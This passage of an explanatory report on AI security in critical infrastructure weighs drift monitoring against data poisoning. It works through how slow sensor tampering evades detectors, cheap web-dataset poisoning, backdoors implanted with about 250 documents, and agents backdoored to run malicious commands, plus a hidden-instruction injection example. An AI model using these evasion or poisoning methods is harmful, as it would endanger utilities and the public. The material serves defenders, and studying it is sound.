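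Lee Coffey of the automation company Rockwell told the same magazine that AI does not fundamentally change how companies should manage cybersecurity. Coffey's colleague Lauren Blocker, who sells cybersecurity services, cited an IBM study in which 97% of organisations reporting AI-related breaches lacked proper access controls for AI. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because organisations without a breach may lack those controls almost as often.

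The practitioners' main premise is that attackers choose the easiest route. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) quotes Apruzzese and colleagues' version of this: "Real attackers don't compute gradients". Gradients show which small changes to an input will most alter a model's output, and many laboratory attacks depend on them. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that real attackers cannot see the gradients of a deployed intrusion detector, and that most defences against gradient-based attacks use a lot of resources for little benefit.

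Michael Smith and Joe Ingram of Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, wrote the August 2025 survey *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*. It supports the practitioners' view of how practical ordinary attacks are, but Smith and Ingram also warn that traditional security assessments often overlook risks specific to AI. An intruder may now want to slow a model down, make its predictions less accurate or flood staff with false alarms, and an assessor who looks only for stolen data would miss all three.

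Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, turn the question of where to spend money into a formula. A robust model resists attacks but is usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. Assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model makes no more errors on attacks than on anything else. The error rates are then:

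- ordinary model: (1 − p)(1 − A) + p
- robust model: 1 − A + z

If all errors are equally harmful, a robust model is as good as an ordinary one when its accuracy equals the ordinary model's accuracy multiplied by the share of inputs that aren't attacks. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having. It also costs far more to train, so Raff and colleagues advise most companies against building one.

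They acknowledge that the answer changes if a successful attack does much more harm than an ordinary error, as it might at a water plant. If it does k times as much harm, the break-even loss of accuracy becomes z = kpA / (1 − p + kp). Suppose one input in 100,000 is an attack. If a successful attack and an ordinary error do equal harm, the operator should give up at most about 0.001 of a percentage point of accuracy. If the attack does 10,000 times as much harm, the operator should accept a loss of up to 8.6 points. The case against robust models therefore depends heavily on how common attacks are and how much more harm they do than ordinary errors, and a water utility can only guess at both.

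Raff and colleagues prefer protection outside the model, such as digital signatures on training records, hand-written rules and expert checks of randomly chosen predictions. They make exceptions where attackers may already have stolen the model, or can buy the product and take it apart. An AI model for pumps that a vendor sells to hundreds of utilities could be one of these exceptions, since an attacker needs only one copy.

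The practitioners would have an operator start by listing everything on its network, taking exposed controllers off the internet, tightening passwords and dividing the network into zones. US agencies share these priorities. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA and Partners Publish Zero Trust Guidance For OT Security* (2026) reports their warning that intruders cross from office networks into OT through weak segmentation, compromised credentials and supply chain vulnerabilities. The agencies recommend zero trust, which means continually checking users and devices instead of trusting whatever is inside the network.

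Practitioners disagree about how far to take this. At a Tokyo panel covered in @IT's *「ネットワーク構成図にない端末」が普通* (2026), one speaker predicted that OT would move away from zero trust and rely on boundaries to delay intruders, because connecting OT to the internet is risky. Another, Mori of NEC Platforms, said that very fine segmentation limited damage at the company's factories, but that staff had to request a policy change every time they rearranged a production line.

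The larger weakness is that zones control which machines may communicate but do not check whether a message is true. A contractor's report with a hidden instruction comes from an approved sender, and a tampered sensor sends its false readings along an approved conduit. Reynolds's claim is convincing for AI features that try to communicate outside their zone, but much less convincing for these inputs.

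### Safety engineers who assume the model will fail

Functional safety is the branch of engineering concerned with control equipment that must work correctly to keep people safe. Its engineers expect components to fail. However good a boiler's controller is, the boiler also has a pressure relief valve that works without it. For an AI model, the same reasoning means denying the model the power to cause harm, so that safety does not depend on the model being right.

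CISA and ASD's ACSC take this position in their principles for AI in OT. They warn that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and that it can produce plausible but false information. Their advice that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions is based on these doubts, so it would apply even if nobody attacked a plant. The advice is less clear about other kinds of AI, because its wording, "AI such as LLMs" (large language models), could include the predictive models that plants use most.

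Some security specialists reason the same way. Mike Carr of the security company Xona Systems told Food Engineering that companies should keep AI tools from directly accessing production equipment and have a person approve any change the tools recommend. Hiroshi Sasaki, who runs the security company Fortinet's OT business in Japan, advises factories to identify the equipment that would do the most damage if it stopped, then work back to the cyber risks that could stop it. Sasaki said in ASCII's *工場で起点とすべきはサイバーより“現場リスク”* (2026) that official guidelines tend to leave out safety measures and manual operation. The OT principles, however, cover both.

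Suppose a model at the water plant recommends a chlorine dose u. An engineer can program the controller to apply min(max(u, L), H), where L and H are the lowest and highest safe doses. The dose then stays between L and H whatever the model recommends, provided the model cannot change the limits. The engineer does not need to know whether a bad recommendation came from drift, poisoning or a software fault.

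This protects less well against errors within the limits, such as holding the dose at L on a day when the river water needs more. It does not help with a model that only gives warnings. If the pump model misses a failing pump, there is no dangerous action to block, and the plant needs another way to find the fault.

A safety engineer would first work out the worst harm each AI output could cause, then add a limit or fallback that works without the AI. CISA and ASD's ACSC similarly ask operators to include the AI's failure states, and ways to bypass it, in existing safety procedures. But they also say that software safety thresholds can shift from fixed settings to anomaly detection as an operator gains experience. If the anomaly detector is a trained model, the plant's safety would again depend on AI.

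### How far the views fit together

An operator can follow much of this advice at once. Suppose a contractor's report contains a hidden instruction to cancel a repair. Good design by the vendor makes the office assistant less likely to obey it, and access controls make it harder for an outsider to submit a report in the contractor's name. If the assistant has no authority over work orders, the worst result is a misleading summary. The researchers warn that the vendor's defence may fail, which is a reason to keep the access controls and the limit on authority.

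The practitioners' standards also overlap with secure by design. Rockwell Automation's *iec 62443 security guide* lists a part of ISA/IEC 62443 on secure product development, so an operator that demands products built to that part is asking the maker to build security in. The agencies want security built into networks from the outset, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Agencies Release New Guidance to Secure Industrial Networks*. The US National Security Agency goes further and advises owners of defence and national security systems to assume that intruders may already be inside, as ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* (2026) reports.

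Some of the advice conflicts. Raff and colleagues recommend regular retraining because an attack designed for the old model may not work on the new one. But each retraining gives someone who can alter the records another chance to poison the model, and safety engineers then have a changed component to assess. Carr wants a person to approve every change that AI recommends for critical infrastructure, whereas Sasaki expects automated attacks to spread so quickly that defenders will have to leave fewer decisions to people.

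### The questions that divide them

How an operator should divide its money and staff time among these approaches depends largely on five questions:

- Can monitoring recognise an attack? The agencies expect logs and accuracy checks to help. If a patient attacker can make poisoning look like drift, normal-looking figures are a poor reason to trust a model.
- Can anyone defeat poisoning and adversarial inputs? If a defence held against adaptive attackers at a reasonable cost, the researchers' objection would lose most of its force and operators could sensibly pay for robust models.
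- How likely are such attacks on working infrastructure? The practitioners' case is strongest if they are rare and intruders have easier ways to do the same damage.
- Do failsafes and human oversight hold when a model fails? Safety engineers can tolerate a fallible model only if the limits around it work and staff notice its mistakes in time.
- Does voluntary guidance change what makers and operators do? The agencies could be right about secure design and still achieve little if vendors ignore them and small utilities cannot insist.

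## Can monitoring tell ordinary drift from an attack?

Monitoring software can usually detect that a model's data has changed, but it is much worse at identifying why. A drought and a tampered sensor can produce the same slow movement in the readings. The usual response to drift is to retrain on recent data, which is what someone poisoning that data wants. Telling drift from an attack normally takes evidence from outside the data stream, such as a second instrument or a record of what staff changed at the plant.

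### Comparing recent inputs with a reference

Many drift detectors compare a recent window of data, such as the past week's readings, with a reference window from a period when the model worked well, often the training data itself. They raise an alarm if the difference between the two windows passes a threshold.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for one variable at a time. For every value x, it takes the share of readings at or below x in each window, and it reports the largest gap between those shares:

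D = max |F_ref(x) − F_new(x)|

If 60% of the reference readings for turbidity fall below some value but only 45% of this week's readings do, D is at least 0.15. With 1,000 independent readings in each window, chance alone would produce a gap above about 0.06 only 5% of the time. With 100,000 readings in each, that threshold drops to about 0.006, so the test flags changes too small to matter to a model. Sensor readings are also not independent, because a river's turbidity at 10:01 is nearly what it was at 10:00, and this causes still more false alarms.

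The population stability index, used in credit scoring, sorts readings into bins. If e is a bin's share of the reference readings and a is its share of the recent ones, the index is the sum over all bins of (a − e) × ln(a / e). Suppose 70% of reference readings were low, 20% medium and 10% high, and this month's shares are 50%, 30% and 20%. The index is then 0.067 + 0.041 + 0.069, or about 0.18. By a common rule of thumb, a value under 0.1 is a small change and one over 0.25 is a large change. This result falls between them, so somebody should look at it. The index ignores movement inside a bin, so it depends on where the bin edges lie.

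Testing variables one by one misses changes in how they move together. Inflow and tank level might each stay within their usual range but stop rising and falling in step. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can catch this because it compares complete sets of readings. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) uses it for malware data with many variables. The method needs a kernel, a function k that is close to 1 for two similar sets of readings and close to 0 for two dissimilar ones:

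MMD² = average k within the reference + average k within the recent data − 2 × average k between them

If both windows come from the same distribution, the terms roughly cancel. The result depends on the kernel, and a high value does not show which sensor's readings changed.

All of these tests use only inputs, so they cannot detect concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged. Suppose a utility switches to a make of pump bearing that vibrates normally until shortly before it fails. For months the readings look the same, but the same reading now carries a higher risk of failure. Conversely, Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) point out in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* that a harmless change in the inputs can set off a false alarm and an expensive, unnecessary retraining.

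### Watching errors, and what to do when answers come late

Concept drift shows up in a model's errors once somebody learns the correct answers. The Drift Detection Method, one of the earliest and most popular drift detectors, tracks the error rate p over n predictions and its standard deviation, s = √(p(1 − p)/n). It stores the values of p and s from when p + s was lowest as p_min and s_min. It gives a warning when p + s rises above p_min + 2s_min and declares drift above p_min + 3s_min. If p + s was lowest when the model had 5% errors over 400 checked predictions, s_min is about 1.1 percentage points, so the method declares drift when p + s passes about 8.3%.

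ADWIN, another drift detector, keeps separate windows of older and newer results and checks whether their averages differ. The Page–Hinkley test adds up departures from the past average and signals drift when the total crosses a threshold. In the system Korycki and Krawczyk describe, a warning starts the saving of recent data, and an alarm replaces the old model with one trained on that data. Anyone who can trigger the alarm and influence the recent data can therefore influence the new model.

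At a plant, the outcomes needed to check a model's predictions may come weeks late, or never. If a crew replaces a bearing on the model's advice, nobody finds out whether the old one would have failed. An attacker who can edit the failure records can also keep the measured error rate low.

In the meantime the operator can watch proxies such as the model's average confidence, the share of pumps it flags, or how often two differently trained models disagree. These take little time or effort to check, but they miss the same failures as the input tests. A model calculates its confidence from the inputs alone, so if the distribution of the inputs stays the same, the distribution of its confidence does too, however wrong the answers have become.

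It is also hard to know how well any of these detectors would work at a real plant. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), a survey with its own experiments, includes artificial data streams because the experimenters know exactly where they put the sudden and gradual drifts. A utility doesn't know exactly where the drifts are in its river data, so it can't check a detector against them in the same way.

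### How a slow change gets past a moving baseline

Engineers use the cumulative-sum rule to catch small changes that persist. Each reading x(t) is expressed in standard deviations of the plant's normal variation, and the rule keeps a running total:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − baseline − k)

The alarm sounds when S exceeds h. The allowance k keeps small departures from the baseline from raising S. Because S cannot fall below zero, a long quiet period does not delay a later alarm. A second, mirror-image total detects falling values.

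This example uses k = 0.5 and h = 5 and ignores random noise for now. An attacker who controls a sensor raises its average reading by 0.4 standard deviations, waits for the next retraining, then raises it by the same amount again. After the first move, each reading adds 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the total stays at zero. If the baseline is fixed, the second move puts the average 0.8 standard deviations above it. The total then grows by 0.3 per reading and passes 5 after 17 readings.

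If each retraining resets the baseline to the latest average, the attacker's readings are never more than 0.4 standard deviations above it, so the total stays at zero and no alarm sounds. Ten rounds move the average by 4 standard deviations, a change that would have set off the alarm within two readings if the attacker had made it all at once.

Noise gives the defender limited help here. If the noise is independent and normally distributed, false alarms occur about 940 readings apart on average, by a standard approximation. A shift of 0.4 standard deviations cuts the average wait for an alarm to about 60 readings, so the attacker in the example would probably get caught even with a moving baseline. A more patient attacker could move by 0.1 standard deviations at a time and cover the same 4 standard deviations in forty rounds. The average wait would then fall only to about 415 readings, and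 staff could easily mistake the alarms for ordinary false ones.

Operators have good reason to reset a detector's baseline, because pumps wear, rivers change with the seasons, and a detector that never adapted would soon be useless. The reset is dangerous when it happens automatically and there is no separate record of earlier baselines.

### Is gradual change probably innocent?

In *AI Data Security*, NSA and its partners tell operators to distinguish drift from poisoning by the pace of change. Gradual change is more likely to be drift, while abrupt and dramatic change is more likely to be an attack, because attackers often want to affect the model quickly and substantially.

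It is sensible to check for ordinary drift first, because rivers, pumps and customers change all the time, whereas few utilities will ever face an attacker who poisons their data slowly. If innocent slow changes outnumbered slow attacks by 200 to 1, someone who called every slow change drift would be right 99.5% of the time.

That person would also miss every slow attack. The rule fits attackers who are in a hurry, such as a gang that wants a ransom this week. A saboteur who wants one pump to fail without warning next winter has good reason to go slowly, and can learn the rule from the same guidance.

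Abrupt changes can also occur without an attack. NSA and its partners list an upstream switch of units from miles to kilometres as one cause of drift, and this would change every affected reading at once. Korycki and Krawczyk give the example of a sensor that suddenly breaks.

The agencies state the rule as a likelihood and don't rely on it alone. They also recommend signed provenance records, which can settle cases that statistics cannot because they reveal a slow edit of the historian as readily as a sudden one. If the signatures match, investigators can turn to the sensors and the river.

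The agencies also recommend retraining regularly on the latest data. This is risky if the operator classes slow change as drift, because a gradual attack relies on the operator mistaking poisoned data for drift and retraining on it. To retrain safely, the operator needs to check the data's provenance first and find an explanation for the change that doesn't rest on its pace.

### Experiments with gradual poisoning

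*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) tested slow poisoning on a detector for internet backbone networks. The detector learned the main patterns of traffic from one week's data and flagged departures from them the next week. It was retrained weekly on data that excluded anything it had flagged. The simulated attacker added a little extra traffic each week along the route of a planned flood, so that the flood would eventually look normal.

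Before poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of floods. When the attacker increased the average traffic on the affected links by 5% a week, it missed 50% after three weeks. At 15% a week, it missed more than 70%, but it also rejected a larger share of the poisoned data early on. With the slower schedules, it rejected only about 5% of the added traffic each week. To make the detector miss 50% of floods after a single week, the attacker had to raise traffic by roughly 18%, so spreading the attack over several weeks made it less conspicuous.

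Rubinstein and colleagues ran this part of the study on simulated traffic that was stable from week to week. They had six months of real traffic, but it varied so much that the detector did not work consistently even without an attacker. They regarded stable traffic as the easy case for the defender, because a learning system cannot distinguish harmless drift from poisoning when the traffic itself is changing.

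Research on water plants was at first more reassuring. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) studied an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses sensor readings and then reconstructs them, using data from SWaT, a scaled-down water treatment plant in Singapore built for security research. A large reconstruction error counted as an anomaly. They retrained the detector only on data that had raised no alarm, and it withstood poisoning for all ten attacks they tried.

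Later results were less reassuring. In *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) simulated seven SWaT attacks that falsify a tank's water level, modelling only the few signals each attack affected. By falsifying one sensor during retraining, they could hide six of the seven attacks, regardless of how many consecutive readings the detector examined at once.

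Attacks in which the false level crept up or down were the easiest to hide. At the detector's usual threshold, a fifth of the normalised range of readings, one or two poisoned samples were enough to hide them. Halving the threshold made many of the attacks fail. On that dataset, the operator could have gained some protection by cutting the threshold to as little as a quarter of its usual value without causing any false alarms.

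Other results in the same study favour the defender:

- Poison designed for the autoencoder never hid the attack from a detector with a different neural-network design, although it did weaken that detector.
- In a simulated chemical plant, the controllers reacted to the false readings and disturbed other signals. Unless the attacker could predict those reactions, the detector raised an alarm.
- Very long attacks are usually impractical, because the plant's own changes wear the poison out and staff have more time to notice.

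Kravchik and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew everything about the detector's design and settings. They consider this realistic for a state-sponsored group, but it is a strong assumption for any other attacker.

Korycki and Krawczyk distinguish two forms of adversarial drift. In the first, an attacker scatters individual false records through the data stream, which can slow or distort a model's response to a real change. In the second, the attacker injects a coherent false pattern, which outlier filters are likely to miss because the records are consistent with one another. This second form can make a detector signal drift that never happened, cancel out the response to real drift, or take up the time of experts who label unusual cases.

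They conclude that existing detectors cannot tell real drift from adversarial drift, because these detectors measure how different the new data is without analysing its content. They propose a neural network that learns the current state of the stream and limits the influence of corrupted records, and it was robust in their experiments. The method relies partly on the expectation that real drift will become increasingly common in the stream, while malicious records will come in bursts and remain a small share. That expectation would not hold for a tampered sensor that reports slightly high all year.

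In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) considered a defender who uses a malware classifier and also sends the 500 most unusual files to human analysts. To succeed, a malicious file has to fool the classifier and stay out of those 500. Against one of the two drift detectors they tested, very large alterations often backfired, because they fooled the classifier but made the file stand out. Adding more poisoned training samples could also lower the attacker's success rate. The other detector was more tolerant of large alterations. Drift monitoring can therefore make an attacker's job harder even when it can't identify the attack, but it is less effective against more restrained attacks.

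Poisoning poses a further risk to systems that label their own training data. *ADAPT* (2025), which presents such a method for malware detection, warns that poisoned samples can make the model reinforce its own mistakes, and calls defence against targeted poisoning an open challenge. The equivalent at a plant would be a pump model whose own "healthy" predictions are used as correct labels in next month's training.

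*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* works out limits on what an attacker can achieve by poisoning a simple detector that flags readings too far from a continually updated average. An unconstrained attacker can poison it effectively, but the right constraints can make the attack arbitrarily difficult. The constraints studied include limits on the attacker's control over the data and a cap on the false-positive rate. The operator would have to enforce such constraints from outside, because the detector's own statistics do not provide them.

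### The cost of false alarms

Tightening a detector's threshold may help catch slow poisoning, but even a low false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a detector checks 10,000 readings a day and wrongly flags 0.1% of them. That is 10 false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year. If the plant suffers one real attack that year and the detector flags it once, only 1 in 3,651 alarms is real, or about 0.03%.

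Checking those alarms at ten minutes each would take about 600 hours a year, or close to a third of a full-time job. A small water utility could hardly spare that much staff time.

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to make this calculation by comparing a system's false positives with the base rate of true positives. To judge a vendor's claim of 99.9% accuracy on normal readings, a buyer needs to multiply the remaining 0.1% by the number of normal readings, which gives the expected number of false alarms.

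To reduce false alarms, detectors like those that Kravchik and colleagues studied raise an alert only if the error stays above the threshold for several readings in a row. If false readings were independent, requiring three in a row would cut the rate from one in a thousand to one in a billion. The actual reduction is much smaller because errors cluster: a sensor that reads high now will probably read high a second later. Waiting for more readings also gives a brief attack time to finish. Grouping related alarms into a single incident saves staff time without that delay.

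A utility that cannot cope with 10 false alarms a day will loosen the alarm threshold, and a loose threshold made gradual poisoning easy to hide in the SWaT experiments. Spending on better sensors or cleaner data can therefore improve security indirectly, by reducing false alarms so that the operator can use a stricter threshold.

### What monitoring has shown outside the laboratory

NSA and its partners support their advice on drift with a hospital study, *Empirical Data Drift Detection Experiments on Real-World Medical Image Data* (Kore et al., 2024). It tested three ways of detecting drift in chest X-rays, including the real drift that came with COVID-19. Monitoring the model's performance alone was a poor way to detect changes in the data, and the detectors' success depended heavily on sample size and patients' characteristics. The agencies therefore suggest that high-stakes users analyse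 input data directly as well as monitoring performance.

That lesson should apply to a plant, though the numbers may differ. A hospital can ask a radiologist to relabel an old X-ray, but an engineer can't go back and measure a river as it was last March. An attacker may also try to avoid detection, which was not a factor with COVID-19.

Evidence closer to infrastructure mostly concerns how much drift there is. Kravchik and colleagues cite work on two datasets recorded at different times on the same water testbed. The process had drifted so much that a detector trained on the older data was useless until it was retrained. They also describe a model of fuel flow in an industrial boiler that needs retraining because the way the fuel is fed varies. These cases, along with the irregular backbone traffic that Rubinstein and colleagues recorded, show that refusing to update a model is not a realistic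 defence.

None of this work measured how many drift alarms at a working plant turned out to be tampering, or how many cases of tampering raised no alarm. These are the figures a utility would most want. Until somebody publishes them for water, energy or transport, claims that a product can distinguish drift from an attack rest on testbeds and simulations.

### Checks that an attacker cannot move along with the data

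The most useful defences compare the data stream with something that the stream cannot change. The cheapest is a frozen reference, which is a signed copy of data from a period the operator trusts. The operator compares each new training set with that copy as well as with last month's data. In the cumulative-sum example, comparing with the frozen reference raises an alarm on the second move, while comparing only with last month's data raises none.

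A frozen reference will eventually trigger alarms for ordinary drift too, which is tolerable if staff treat an alarm as something to explain, not as proof of an attack. Comparing this January with earlier Januaries removes much of the seasonal change. When the plant really has changed, staff can adopt a new reference, but they should do it deliberately and record the reason. The method fails if the poisoning began before staff froze the reference.

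The operator can also set aside records of real past failures and known attacks, never train on them, and test every new model on them. Missing a failure that the old model caught is a reason not to deploy the new one, whatever the drift statistics show. The records must come from a trusted source. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) added attack records equal to 1% of one detector's "normal" training data, and its score on clean test data fell from 0.88 to 0.44 out of 1. A test set with the same contamination might have hidden the damage.

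Independent sensors help distinguish ordinary drift from an attack. If the river gets cloudier, two turbidity meters should both show it, and the difference between their readings should stay near zero. If someone tampers with one meter, the difference grows. The cumulative-sum rule works well on this difference because its baseline should not change with the seasons. A meter that slowly loses its calibration also makes the difference grow, so someone still has to test a water sample by hand.

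The sensors have to be independent. Kravchik and colleagues warn that duplicate sensors protect against faults but not against a targeted attack, since they often share a location, a level of protection and a supplier. A second meter of a different make, on a separate connection, protects better against such an attack than an identical one installed beside the first.

Physical laws provide another reference that does not drift. For a tank with surface area A, the level should change by (inflow − outflow) × Δt / A over a time Δt. If a tank of 500 square metres takes in 300 cubic metres an hour and releases 250, its level should rise by 10 centimetres an hour. If an attacker makes the inflow meter read 1% high, the hourly error is only 6 millimetres, but it accumulates, so a slow attacker gains nothing by waiting. After a day, the calculated level is about 14 centimetres above the measured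 one.

Leaks and imperfect meters also cause discrepancies, so the operator has to learn how large a discrepancy is normal. An attacker who controls all the related sensors could also keep the false readings consistent. The chemical plant simulation showed that this is much harder than falsifying one sensor, because the attacker has to predict how the rest of the process will respond.

Finally, a person should approve each retraining. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* includes a scheme that retrains only when a detector finds drift, not on a fixed schedule. Retraining less often gives an attacker fewer chances to poison the model, but if the process is automatic, an attacker can trigger it by faking drift. Before approving, an engineer can check the signatures, review the comparison with the frozen reference, and find out whether something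 at the plant, such as a new chemical supplier or a dry summer, explains the change. If nobody can name a cause, the operator should keep the old model running where that is safe and send someone to inspect the sensors.

At a utility with one technician, this approval could easily become a formality. A vendor that serves many utilities could do the statistical comparison for all of them and send each a short list of unexplained changes. The technician would still do the last step, because they know about local changes such as the replacement of the intake screen in May.

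## Can poisoned training data be kept out or made harmless?

An operator can keep most poisoned data out of its own records if it controls who writes to them, and it can limit the effect of some of the rest. It has much less control over the data used to train a model it buys. Different defences also stop different attacks. For example, the agencies' advice to add enough good records to outnumber the bad ones may help against general damage to a model, but it failed against backdoors in the experiments that tested it most directly.

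### Four ways in

Poison can reach a plant's models through public web data, a supplier's model, the operator's own sensor records, or the feedback used for retraining.

Developers train language models on text from millions of websites, many of which let strangers post. A water utility's AI office assistant has learned from this text, which the utility never sees. A supplier's model can be poisoned by the same text or by someone at the supplier, and it may go to hundreds of customers.

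An operator's own records pass through several systems and people before they are used for training. Ozbek and colleagues list exports from the historian, archived sensor traces, engineering workstations, alarm logs and staff annotations. An intruder could corrupt the data at any of these points, and so could an honest mistake. If an engineer logs a past attack as starting later than it did, some of the attack's readings stay in the archive as normal operation, and a detector trained on the archive learns to treat such readings as normal.

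Poisoning through feedback may require the least access. If a model learns from maintenance crews' comments, an attacker needs only an account that can submit them, and can add comments slowly enough that the change looks like drift.

Attackers can also tamper with the documents that a language model looks up while it works, although these are not training data. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded more than 90% of the time with five malicious documents per targeted question.

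### What the attacker gains, and why correct labels hide it

Some poisoning attacks, called availability attacks, make the model worse overall. A targeted attack instead changes the model's answer for one chosen input, such as the wear pattern of a particular pump. Unlike most backdoors, it doesn't require the attacker to change the live data.

Falling test scores can reveal an availability attack, but a targeted attack, such as a backdoor, barely affects the scores because the operator's test records do not include the input the attacker chose.

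The simplest way to poison data is to change labels, such as marking a failed pump as healthy, but a mechanic who remembers the failure could spot the error. In a clean-label attack, the attacker leaves every label correct and makes small changes to the data itself. One version, called feature collision, exploits how neural networks classify inputs. A network first turns an input into a list of numbers, called features, and then classifies those features. The attacker takes a picture of a frog, correctly labelled "frog", and adjusts it until its features nearly match those of one particular picture of a truck, though people still see a frog. A model that learns to classify those features as "frog" will then label the truck picture "frog" too.

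Manual inspection does little to catch poisoned data that is correctly labelled. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a test in which 48 professional annotators examined 16 kinds of attack and missed over 86% of the poisons that had altered features and correct labels. Plant data would probably be even harder to check by eye, because people can't interpret a table of vibration readings as easily as they can recognise an object in an image.

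### Buying and editing pieces of the web

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, showed how cheaply an outsider could poison data that developers collect from the web. One method was to buy expired domain names. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses from which each user downloads the pictures, so anyone who buys a listed site's expired domain can put a different picture at the old address.

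Drawing on this work, the NSA and its partners say that about $1,000 often buys enough control of a dataset to poison it effectively, and that $60 is sometimes enough. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* gives $60 as the price of poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, which would be about 40,000 images.

The other method was to time edits to Wikipedia, which publishes a snapshot of its contents twice a month on a known schedule. A malicious edit made just before the snapshot stays in the published copy even if a volunteer reverses it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

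### How 250 documents implanted a backdoor

The 2023 work showed that attackers could get poisoned data into a training dataset, but not how much they would need. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens (word fragments) of text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. They wanted the models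 to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce nonsense.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the normal training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. By comparison, Souly and colleagues note that poisoning 6.5% of Wikipedia would affect about 0.27% of DOLMA, a widely used training set.

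The study has important limits. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour that staff would notice at once. The team also did not test whether the backdoor would survive post-training, the later stages in which developers turn a model that continues text into an assistant. In a related experiment, they gave a model a backdoor that switched its output from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

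Two studies in 2026 examined the steps before and after those that Souly and colleagues tested. An attacker first has to get poisoned documents past the developer's filters. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often text posted as public comments would get through, using stored copies of web pages to avoid disturbing real sites. Comment sections appeared on 3.4% of pages. Of the poison inserted in place of real comments, 71.9% survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of what remained passed the quality filters. Multiplying these figures gives a success rate of about 0.13% per page. An attacker would therefore need to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, which automated posting software could manage.

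Graf and colleagues also trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The models picked up the bias, but post-training on clean data removed much of it. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million parameters or more kept under 15%.

Larger models were, by contrast, more vulnerable to a more dangerous backdoor. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained agents that operate a computer by issuing commands. They poisoned only the first stage of training and used clean data in every later stage. The poisoned documents taught the model to download and run an attacker's program whenever the trigger appeared. When poison made up 0.1% of the text, the largest agent (4 billion parameters) issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test requests, compared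 with 13.1% for the smallest. The poisoned agents did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks.

The trigger in that test was a file path containing a particular company's name. Such paths appear naturally in the victim's own requests, so the attacker would not need access to the live system. The largest agent's figure dropped to 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to plant.

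These results do not show that 250 documents could take over a plant's agent. At 0.1%, the poison amounted to about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut it to 2,500, with the rare string as the trigger, the agent issued the command on 1.4% of requests in a single training run. It seems to take far more poison to teach a model complicated behaviour than to make it produce gibberish. Still, an operator would be unlikely to accept a 1.4% chance of sabotage in an agent that can change pumping schedules.

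### Does it help to outnumber the poison?

If only a few training samples are poisoned, NSA and its partners advise developers to add clean data to "outnumber" them, until the model "forgets" them. They suggest data augmentation, which means creating new samples by slightly varying existing ones.

For backdoors, the 250-document study is strong evidence against this advice. It used few poisoned samples, and training on more than 20 times as much clean text made no clear difference. Souly and colleagues found the same when they fine-tuned a finished model (trained it further on a smaller dataset). Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly affected a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests.

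Adding clean data can even make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier of handwritten digits on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the false label "7", along with correctly labelled images of other digits. When they put the patch on test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the classifier labelled 9.8% of them as 7. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5%.

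The clean images probably helped the model single out the patch. In the first training set, the digits 0 to 4 always came with the patch, so either the digits or the patch could predict the label "7". The clean images showed those digits without the patch and without that label, which left only the patch as a predictor. Clarke and colleagues saw a similar effect in language models, and it was strongest when the clean examples closely matched the poisoned ones in task and format, as the data produced by augmentation does. Unrelated data weakened the backdoor without fully removing it.

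A plant's archive usually contains plenty of matching clean records already, so these experiments do not prove that a utility would harm itself by adding more, but they do mean that it cannot count on more data to remove a backdoor. If the operator does not know which records are poisoned, augmentation also copies those, and the ratio of clean to poisoned data stays the same.

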